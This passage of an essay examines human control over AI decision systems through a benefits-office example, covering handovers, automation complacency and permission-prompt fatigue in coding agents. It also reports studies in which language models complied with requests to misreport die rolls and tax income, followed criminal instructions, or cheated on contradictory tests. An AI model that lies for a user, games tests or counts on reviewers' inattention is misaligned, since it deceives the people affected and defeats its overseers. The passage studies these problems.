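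Spotting a growth is a perceptual skill with a definite target, so a decline in it does not show that people would also become worse at recognising unfairness. There is very little direct evidence on moral skill. Cheng and colleagues measured a change in attitude after a single conversation, and the change may not have lasted. Sharma and colleagues could not observe skills at all, and they point out that losing a skill need not disempower anybody. Few people, for example, are worse off because they navigate by satellite and can no longer steer by the stars. But Sharma and colleagues do count the loss as disempowering when a person needs the skill to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values, and moral skill fits that description fairly well.

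A proper test would have to follow people for years. Researchers could compare caseworkers who had used a score for three years with others who had not, take the score away, and give both groups files in which some details matter morally, such as a disabled child or a letter from a grandmother. They could then count how many people in each group noticed those details, without having to agree on the right decision. Until then, Vallor's argument is a plausible prediction about moral skill, with some support from a neighbouring field.

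If she is right, the mammogram results become more worrying. The most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong advice, presumably because they had spent years reading images for themselves. An office whose new staff have always worked with a score may eventually have nobody with that kind of experience.

### Is it the caseworker's own doing?

One could object that nobody forces the caseworker to do any of this. If she stops thinking because the software offers her an answer, the failure is hers, and blaming the software lets her off too lightly. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues concede much of this objection. They observe that people have always taken ready-made answers from codes of conduct, routine and authority figures, and that a decision support system is one more source of them.

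The objection is right about some cases. A man who asks a chatbot to write a break-up message and sends it unread has still chosen to delegate, even though he didn't write the message. Much the same is true of a caseworker who has plenty of time but never opens a file.

But "renunciation" is the wrong word for much of what the experiments found. Chanda's physicians read and judged the sources but were misled. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned how to check a language model's output, and many were probably trying to. Krügel's participants underestimated the advice's influence on them, and people can't decide to resist an influence they underestimate.

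Defaults also differ from habits in where they come from. A caseworker who recognises a wage payment at a glance relies on a routine she built through thousands of her own decisions, and she can usually say what she looks for. She has no such connection to a default that somebody else set. Authority is a closer comparison, since people often obey a superior against their better judgement. But a superior can hear her objection and take responsibility for the order, whereas a chatbot will not share the blame, even though it can reply to her objection and may well agree with it.

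The caseworker's manager also made choices that matter here, requiring her to close 40 files a day and to explain herself only when she rejects a suggestion. Both rules could easily have been different. If the manager also required a reason for accepting a suggestion, following the advice would no longer be easier to defend than rejecting it, although each file would take longer. A manager who keeps the present rules can expect most suggestions to go through unexamined, and shares responsibility when they do.

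## Can a human supervisor take control when it matters?

The benefits office might decide that clicking through 40 suggestions a day is a poor use of a caseworker's time and switch to a semi-autonomous system, which leaves her only some of the files. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues point out that such a system raises the same moral questions as an autonomous system while the software has control, and much the same questions as decision support once the caseworker has the file. The problem specific to semi-autonomous systems is the *handover*, the transfer of control between a system and a person, in either direction. A caseworker who receives a file gains moral control over it only if she is able to exercise that control.

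### Twenty minutes before the payment run

On Thursday at 4.40 pm, the software reaches the family's file, cannot classify the deposits, and sends the file to the caseworker. The office makes its payments at 5 pm, which leaves her twenty minutes. Whether she is really in control during that time depends mostly on choices other people made much earlier.

Somebody or something has to notice that the case needs a person. The software can flag a case when the score falls close to the threshold, but not when the score is wrong and far from the threshold, as with the grandmother's loans after the change in the law. The caseworker would then have to step in unprompted, but she sees a file only if she goes looking for it.

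A supervisor also needs enough time to take control. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites research finding that drivers don't slow down enough for a curve unless they look across it about five to eight seconds beforehand. If a car hands over control three seconds before the curve, the driver is formally in charge but probably can't take the curve safely.

People also differ greatly in how quickly they take over. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and they took longer if they had been busy with another task. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds. If engineers allow only enough time for the average driver, the slowest drivers will not have enough.

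The caseworker has minutes instead of seconds, but she needs half an hour to read the family's bank records. Handovers also tend to arrive together, which can overwhelm a procedure that works well for a single file. If a new law makes the software uncertain about 300 files on the same morning, she can read only 16 of them properly in an eight-hour day, and the last family will wait almost four weeks.

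The caseworker also needs useful information from the software. A message such as "three deposits, sender unknown, no employer on record" gives her somewhere to look, whereas "unable to classify" leaves her to start from nothing. She must also be in a fit state to decide and still know how to. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein formally require that whoever holds control always be able to act competently. This applies to the software too, so the caseworker shouldn't hand back a file that the software still can't handle.

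### If nobody answers

Suppose the caseworker has gone home. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues note that programmers must decide in advance what happens next, and that the system may either get stuck or carry on fully autonomously. Getting stuck can do harm, even if it sounds cautious. If the software holds every payment until somebody responds, the family loses its rent money although nobody decided to suspend the payments.

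Zilberstein describes a system as being in a *live state* if it can still reach its goal, perhaps with human help, and at a *dead end* if it can't. The Mars rover Curiosity enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities. It keeps its battery charged and stays in contact with Earth while it waits for engineers to make a new plan. A rover that ran its battery flat and could not recharge it would be at a dead end.

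For the family, continuing to pay seems to be the safe state, because the office can stop payments next week but can't undo an eviction. The ministry may disagree if it rarely recovers money from people who have cheated. Which state is safe therefore depends on whose losses count, and a programmer who sets the system to suspend payments has made that choice for everyone.

Zilberstein distinguishes two types of semi-autonomous system by whether they plan for human intervention. The first type plans as if it were the only actor. A robot vacuum cleaner of this type doesn't plan for the possibility that its owner will carry it upstairs, and if she does, it starts again from wherever she puts it down. The second type includes human actions, and uncertainty about them, in its plan. A vacuum cleaner of this type might text its owner to ask her to carry it upstairs.

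In the benefits office, the first type could undo the caseworker's work. She reads the grandmother's letter on Friday and restores the payments. That night, the software finds the same three deposits and suspends the payments again, because its plan doesn't account for her decision. Software of the second type could record that she had accepted an explanation, and could pass her the file on Tuesday to allow for the two days she usually needs. But builders can only plan for interventions they anticipate. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues describe systems of this type that offer the operator a set of predefined branches. If the branches are "suspend" and "continue", she can't pay the rent directly to the landlord while she investigates, even though that might protect both the family and the public money.

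A system of the second type is *strong*, in Zilberstein's terms, if it always stays in a safe state even when people are slow or make mistakes. It can do this by overriding human actions that would lead to a dead end. This is attractive for a car heading towards a wall. In an office, it would let the software overrule the supervisor in the cases its builders considered most serious, so the system would achieve its strength by reducing her control.

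### Why better systems have rustier supervisors

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues observe that operators of fixed automatic machinery can already be unready to take over, and that learning systems may make this problem worse. A system that learns to handle more situations needs its operator less often, so the operator gets more used to doing nothing. Suppose software processes 200 files a day and passes 5 percent of them to a caseworker, who gets ten a day. After an upgrade, it passes on one in a thousand, and she gets one a week. That file is also likely to be harder than the old ones, because the software can now handle the easy ones itself.

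This problem is much older than machine learning. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on software agents, describes Norman Mackworth's experiments from 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for rare signals detected far fewer after the first half hour. The essay also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which describes how designers leave people to monitor a system that usually runs smoothly, which gives them little chance to stay aware of what is happening or to practise taking over.

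In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, also summarised in the essay, people with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the problems that the aid failed to report, while people without an aid missed 3 percent. The essay links these findings to the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disengaged suddenly over the Atlantic. The pilots had little practice in flying by hand and did not understand the situation, and all 228 people on board died.

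A system can become safer overall even as its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose the old software wrongly suspends payments to 50 families in every 1,000 files and the caseworker catches 80 percent of these errors, so 10 families lose their money. The new software makes only 10 errors, but the caseworker is out of practice and catches 40 percent, so 6 families lose their money. However, a family whose payments are wrongly suspended now has only a 40 percent chance of the caseworker correcting the error, down from 80 percent. An office that looks only at the total number of errors will record an improvement and miss the decline in the supervisor's ability to correct them.

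### Feeling responsible for a crash

Removing the dangerous options from a supervisor's screen can help her when she has seconds to act. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects her sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound announced the handover. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

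An AI system seemed to grey out unsafe actions. Depending on their group, participants could select any of the six actions, or only four, two or one. The researchers had actually simulated the AI and made it perfectly accurate in the first nine flights, so the right action was always available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Faas and colleagues wanted everyone to experience at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility.

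Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Performance over the first nine flights followed the same pattern: people with one option made better decisions, while people with two did no better than people with six. The one-option group was also faster. Removing four bad options out of six therefore brought no measurable gain in safety, while removing the last alternative improved safety but made people feel less responsible.

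Participants also rated how responsible the AI system and its developer were. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the system did not differ either, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. It does not make clear which group held the system more responsible, so the study can't show that responsibility simply moved from the person to the system.

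The one-option group could still reject the suggested action, though people across all groups did so in less than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing could not have saved the drone. They warn designers against adding worthless options to make an overseer look responsible. Their results suggest why this might tempt someone, since people with two options felt as responsible as people with six.

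No participant could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, so no group had moral control over it. Yet the people with several buttons felt more responsible than the people with one, which suggests that they were responding to the appearance of choice. Conversely, an overseer with real control might not feel in control if the screen looked restrictive.

The study also measured felt responsibility, which is different from actual responsibility, and it used a single statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Nobody was hurt and few participants probably had experience with drones, so professional pilots might answer differently. But the finding is a good reason to distrust an office that defends its procedures by pointing out that its caseworkers feel in charge.

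### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming this person, the nearest operator, protects the technological system. Elish stresses that this can result from the structure of a system and the way journalists report accidents, without anyone planning it.

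Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of secondary cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned and backup pumps started, but a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. Other valves that should have been open were still closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also couldn't see the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

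Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks of the accident. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects to treating those actions in isolation, because designers had built a control room that gave the operators false information, and managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with a pipe.

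Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, connect the idea to what diplomats discussing autonomous weapons call "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy. They also set out six dimensions of control that a NATO research group developed: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. All six are matters of degree. The operators at Three Mile Island had ample ability to affect the system, since they could and did switch off the pumps, but they understood very little of the situation. An operator with power but little understanding is in a particularly bad position, because she can cause the harm she will be blamed for.

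The caseworker at 4.40 pm is in a similar position. If she suspends the payments and the family turns out to be honest, the record will show only that a named official reviewed the file.

### Tempe and Key Largo

Elish opens with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the driver.

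The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and had done little to supervise its drivers or to counter the inattention that such work produces. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

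This case fits Elish's idea only in part. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver therefore had some control and failed to use it, which makes her position quite different from that of an operator misled by a water gauge. Still, Uber had given one person a task that people do badly, according to decades of research, and rarely checked whether she was doing it. Only she faced criminal charges. A moral crumple zone can exist even when the person in it deserves some of the blame, because blaming her may lead people to overlook what others did wrong.

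In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame differently, assigning 67 percent of the responsibility for a 2019 crash to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. The car, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on, had run through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her companion. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. Tesla argued that pressing the accelerator overrode the car's speed control and that he alone was at fault. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

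The driver in Key Largo was at least as careless as the one in Tempe, so the drivers' conduct doesn't explain why the outcomes for the companies differed. Much of the difference comes from the kind of proceeding. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, while a criminal court has to convict or acquit the person a prosecutor chose to charge. The two cases also involved different systems and different states, and one verdict doesn't establish a general rule. But the Florida verdict shows that blaming the supervisor doesn't always protect the manufacturer, at least where victims can sue and a jury hears how the company designed and sold its system.

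### Agents that ask permission

AI coding agents may edit files, run commands and send data to other computers. By default, many have asked the user to approve each risky step. Each request is a small handover of control to the user, who may face dozens or hundreds a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt, and most of these users had a rule so broad that it allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

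A 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve commands without reading them. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfectly careful user would approve the other 990, or 99 percent, which is only one percentage point less than a user who approved everything. A user who approved 97 percent would have refused 30 commands, more than safety required. Telling careful users from careless ones requires knowing how many of the dangerous commands each of them stopped.

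Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for a whole task, which suggests that people do think when a question seems worth their attention. Even this comparison is imperfect, since a programmer may reject a plan in favor of a design she prefers, while few people have preferences about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a separate model that checks each action,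 blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly let through. If people behaved the same way at work, having them check everything the classifier passed would catch about 5 percent of its mistakes.

These are a company's own data in support of a product change. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted folder would not have hurt them, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The published comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the fiftieth prompt as at the first. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not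 explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Reading a prompt carefully may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script. Even an attentive user who sees such a prompt is in the same position as the caseworker whose screen shows only "high risk".

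### Trust, fatigue and experience

Rising approval over time is better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, but it can also have an innocent explanation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. They sorted the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of proposals in the tenth of reviews with the least experience and 42.4 percent in the tenth with the most. Their detailed comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rose tended to be those who commented less. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient.

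Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains why reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented less. But they did not measure the code's quality directly, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a longer queue more than slower reading. Only a count of the faults that reviewers missed could show whether habituation or better code explains the change.

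Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, a share that rose to over 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of work steps in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic suggests that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

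That kind of supervision can work well for mistakes that users can see and reverse. A programmer who watches an agent rewrite the wrong function can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent has already published a confidential file, stopping it won't undo the disclosure. In the benefits office, a supervisor who watches the daily totals can restore a payment but may not be able to recover the tenancy a claimant lost without it.

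Letting users set rules in advance would avoid constant prompts, but the first evidence on this is discouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with step-by-step approval and with automated review while an agent simulated a day of everyday tasks. Some of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had requested. As Salerno, Gao and colleagues summarise in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), across 113 participants, users' own rules blocked fewer of these actions than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when prompted.

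Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants weighed an action's risk, its fit with the task, and the environment the agent was running in. They checked less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. The researchers advise developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. Otherwise, a system could permanently stop asking for permission because a tired user had approved requests without paying attention.

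Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. When the classifier blocks an action it judges dangerous, Claude usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve each step. By then, the user may not have seen a prompt for hours, and the agent has probably run into something unusual. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People most need practice for these decisions, and the new default takes that practice away.

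## Do people act less honestly when a machine acts for them?

The caseworkers described so far mostly wanted to decide well, but delegation can also appeal to people because it lets them profit from something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Suppose the head of the benefits office earns a bonus for money recovered. She would probably never order her staff to treat grandmothers' loans as wages, but she might turn a dial in the software from "accuracy" towards "savings" and avoid asking where the savings come from.

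In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues report 13 experiments on this kind of temptation. They call the person being acted for the *principal*, and the person or machine that carries out the instructions the *agent*.

### Ten rolls of a die

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. Researchers have used the task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts real behaviour such as fare-dodging on public transport.

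The first experiment had 597 American participants. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to delegate the reports to a simple program. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, so to cheat they had to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". Others chose one of three sets of training examples, from a player who was honest, one who sometimes cheated, or one who always reported a six. The rest set the program's goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

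A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the delegation groups report the rolls themselves if they preferred. About half delegated, and the table includes only those who did.

| How participants made their reports | Participants in the first and second experiments | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 and 205 | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | 142 and 104 | about 75% |
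| Chose training examples | 150 and 103 | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | 153 and 99 | about 15% |

### Getting a lie without asking for one

Köbis and colleagues start from the idea that people often pass up profitable dishonesty because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. A vague instruction weakens this restraint, because the person giving it can get the dishonest result without stating it, and can tell herself or others that she never asked for it. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

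This kind of moral distance is older than AI. Tontrup and Sprigman note in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* that people often delegate selfish decisions to other people to reduce their own responsibility.

The head of the benefits office wants the savings, expects the software to find them somehow, and collects the bonus. Bratman observed that people normally leave parts of a plan open, but she has left open the one part she would find hard to defend. The choice is still hers, and others may fairly ask her to answer for it. But because she never put the intention into words, she can avoid recognising it as her own. Fischer and Ravizza's critics worried about this kind of evasion. She may also not notice what sort of official she is becoming.

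Vague instructions don't explain all of the cheating, because about a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules also cheated, compared with 5 percent of those who reported their own die rolls. The researchers had not expected this. It may be easier to write a false rule before the die is rolled than to look at a one and report a six.

The researchers also inferred the moral cost from behaviour rather than measuring it directly. They asked participants about guilt and responsibility afterwards but found no clear pattern in the answers.

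About half of the participants in every group delegated, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so with the vaguer interfaces, where they could set a goal or choose examples. Other experiments have also found that many people delegate when they can. Participants in the economic games of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* handed a language model at least 20 percent of decisions in every situation, and more than half of the decisions about whether to trust another player. Delegating could protect them from blame for a selfish choice, but it also saved them from writing a justification, and some may have delegated only for that reason.

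### Confusion, indifference or permission?

Some participants may not have cared about a few cents. Copying ten numbers honestly takes no thought, but only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. If everyone had set the dial at random, about 14 percent would have counted as honest, which is almost exactly what the experiments found.

But random choice can't explain the whole pattern. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. So at least a quarter of all dial users chose the profit end, about twice as many as would by chance.

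Others may have misunderstood the dial. "Accuracy" and "profit" both sound like good things, so a person who chose the middle might have thought it was a sensible balance. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this explanation in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025) with 788 people who all used the same kind of dial. Half of them could preview what the program would report at each setting for ten sample rolls. People with the preview tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for people without it, but their final settings were no more honest. The average final setting was 4.3 out of 7 with the preview and 4.1 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

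Engelmann and colleagues also changed the labels for half of the participants, from "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". The average setting fell from 4.8 to 3.6. With the neutral labels, the most common choice was maximum profit, which 31 percent of people selected. With the moral labels, it was complete honesty, at 30 percent. (Another 20 percent set their dial to "maximize cheating" anyway.)

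These results make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for most of the cheating, but they also complicate the original account. People who had seen exactly what the program would report cheated as much as the others, though they could hardly claim not to know. Not having to name or spell out the dishonesty seems to matter more than not knowing about it. Even with the dial marked "cheating", far fewer participants were honest than with the explicit rules in the earlier experiments, although the samples differed.

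Neither team has ruled out a simpler explanation. The researchers had put a setting called "maximize profit" on the dial, so a participant could reasonably infer that they didn't mind if she used it. The word "cheating" signaled that they did mind. On this reading, she had only misjudged the rules and wasn't hiding anything from herself. Similarly, an official in the benefits office who finds "savings" on a dial may assume that the ministry has approved every way of achieving them.

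Two of Engelmann's co-authors also worked on the original experiments, so this was not an independent replication. The evidence would be stronger if an unconnected team repeated the full comparison between interfaces.

### Agents that refuse and agents that comply

People can now instruct software in ordinary language, so they can hint at what they want. In a third study, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Scientific American quotes a participant who asked the agent to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

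By the principals' own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for dishonest reports. This is close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. Outside raters judged 40 percent of the instructions dishonest, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some principals may have understated how much their instructions hinted at cheating. This task provided no evidence that principals asked machines for more cheating than they asked of people.

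Human agents, however, complied much less often than GPT-4. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them more if they reported what the principal wanted. When the principal wanted a six every time, the human agents complied in 42 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 93 percent. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa.

A principal who wants a person to lie for her needs that person to cooperate, and often they won't. At these rates, 100 such requests would produce 42 complete lies through human agents and 93 through GPT-4, so cheating would more than double even though no one had become less honest.

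Köbis and colleagues then repeated the test with three more models and with requests meant for machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. The researchers tried to stop the cheating with three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reporting of the die was dishonest, and a statement that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each message in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instruction.

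GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with any of the six combinations. The other three still cheated in most cases unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the principal's instruction. Rahwan considers this remedy impractical because a person who wants to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it. A deployer could add the sentence automatically, as the researchers did, but would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition for it.

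### A tax with a charity at the other end

The die-roll task has no obvious victim, so the researchers repeated the study with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35 percent tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, which most participants strongly supported.

This time, principals did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 percent. Raters who read the instructions could not detect the difference. The analysis covered 695 principals. The researchers had excluded another 257 people whose instructions were unusable, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

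When principals wanted to declare no income, human agents complied in 26 percent of cases and the machine agent in 61 percent. But in the values Köbis and colleagues report, people were no more likely than the machine to be completely honest, since both declared the full income in 35 percent of cases. The main difference in this task was that most of the remaining people declared part of the income, which the machine rarely did. The general pattern for guardrails was similar, although milder messages at the end of the principal's instruction also worked for every model except Llama.

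A principal can also delegate without giving instructions, by choosing an agent whose record suits them. In a supplementary experiment, principals saw agents' past die-roll reports and preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A ministry that buys whichever fraud software has recovered the most money elsewhere may do something similar, even if its purchasing documents never mention honest families.

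### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and later models vary a great deal. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. Four resisted, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost always complied with requests to misreport a die roll, so a model that refuses to cover up a crime may still tell a small lie.

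Models from different developers differed just as much in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026). Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated in nearly every run. DeepSeek cheated in 78 percent of runs when another agent was silent, 98 percent after a message from a cheating agent, and 45 percent after a message from an honest one.

The wording of an instruction also affects whether a model cheats when nobody has asked it to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents had to write software to a specification and were told that the work would be "accepted when all tests pass", but one test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated in 88 percent of the relevant runs. When the researchers added one sentence about which requirement took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of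 them. A plain prohibition was less reliable in *CheatBench* (2026), where reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but did not always prevent it.

These studies used different tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how often a current model would misreport a die roll. They do suggest that a vague instruction creates two risks: a dishonest principal can avoid asking for what she wants, and an honest principal can get a result she would have forbidden. Rahwan points out that we cannot tell from the words "maximize my profit" in a log which kind of principal wrote them.

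Developers may also have little commercial reason to build agents that refuse. Nils Köbis argues in the same interview that the market often rewards systems that satisfy users, whether or not their demands are ethical. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes another obstacle. In its theoretical model, AI agents that at first increase cooperation can eventually make cooperative people less common and so reduce demand for such agents.

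### From 25 cents to a public office

No one could gain more than 25 cents by cheating in the first two experiments. Participants worked alone and had no supervisor, colleagues or professional reputation to consider. The link between die-roll cheating and fare-dodging suggests that the task measures something real about people's honesty, but it doesn't show that a dial would affect officials the way it affected these participants.

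The effect could be weaker or stronger in an office. Auditors and professional pride may restrain the head of the benefits office, while a savings target may make her less honest. Responsibility is also more divided than in the experiments, where one person gave the instruction and took the money. A minister may set the target while a manager sets the dial, and each can assume that the other has thought about the families. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out collusion and other social complications.

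Real cases show that organisations do pursue broad profit goals through software, but people's motives are harder to establish. Köbis and colleagues describe RealPage's rental-pricing software as marketed for "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage over the software, alleging an unlawful pricing scheme. Even if the allegation is true, we would still not know whether landlords chose the software to avoid openly agreeing with one another.

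Engelmann's experiment provides the clearest evidence for designers, because it changed only the labels and kept the dial, the rolls and the payments the same. The form of an instruction can therefore affect a person's moral choice even when the task and the reward do not change. Köbis and colleagues advise designers to avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always to let people do the task themselves. In the language-model studies, 74 percent of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

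In the benefits office, a preview of the suspensions that each setting would cause might not be enough, since a preview made no difference to the dial users. The software could instead stop no payments until the head has written down which doubtful deposits it may count as wages. She might still choose a harsh rule, but she would have to state it. She couldn't replace the whole dial with such rules, because goals are useful for cases nobody can foresee, but she could write them for the few questions that determine whether an honest family can pay its rent.

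## Who controls the outcome when AI agents act alone or in networks?

Suppose the benefits office stops sending doubtful files to its caseworker and lets the software suspend payments on its own. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues conclude that moral agency is possible only with a human in the loop, so on their account the office would give up moral agency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can control a system they do not operate, provided it tracks the right reasons and its behaviour traces to someone fit to answer for it. The disagreement affects what the office must do before it makes the change, and it matters even more for AI agents, which often work through other agents and through services that several companies run.

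### Does control need a person in the loop?

The argument against automatic suspensions begins with the fact that no human operator intends to stop this particular family's payments. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues make an exception where programmers have considered every possible situation, but nobody can do that for a system that keeps learning. People discover what such a system does only when harm appears, and they regain control by taking over or unplugging it. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues would therefore trust an autonomous system only with functions where no fatal consequences can be expected.

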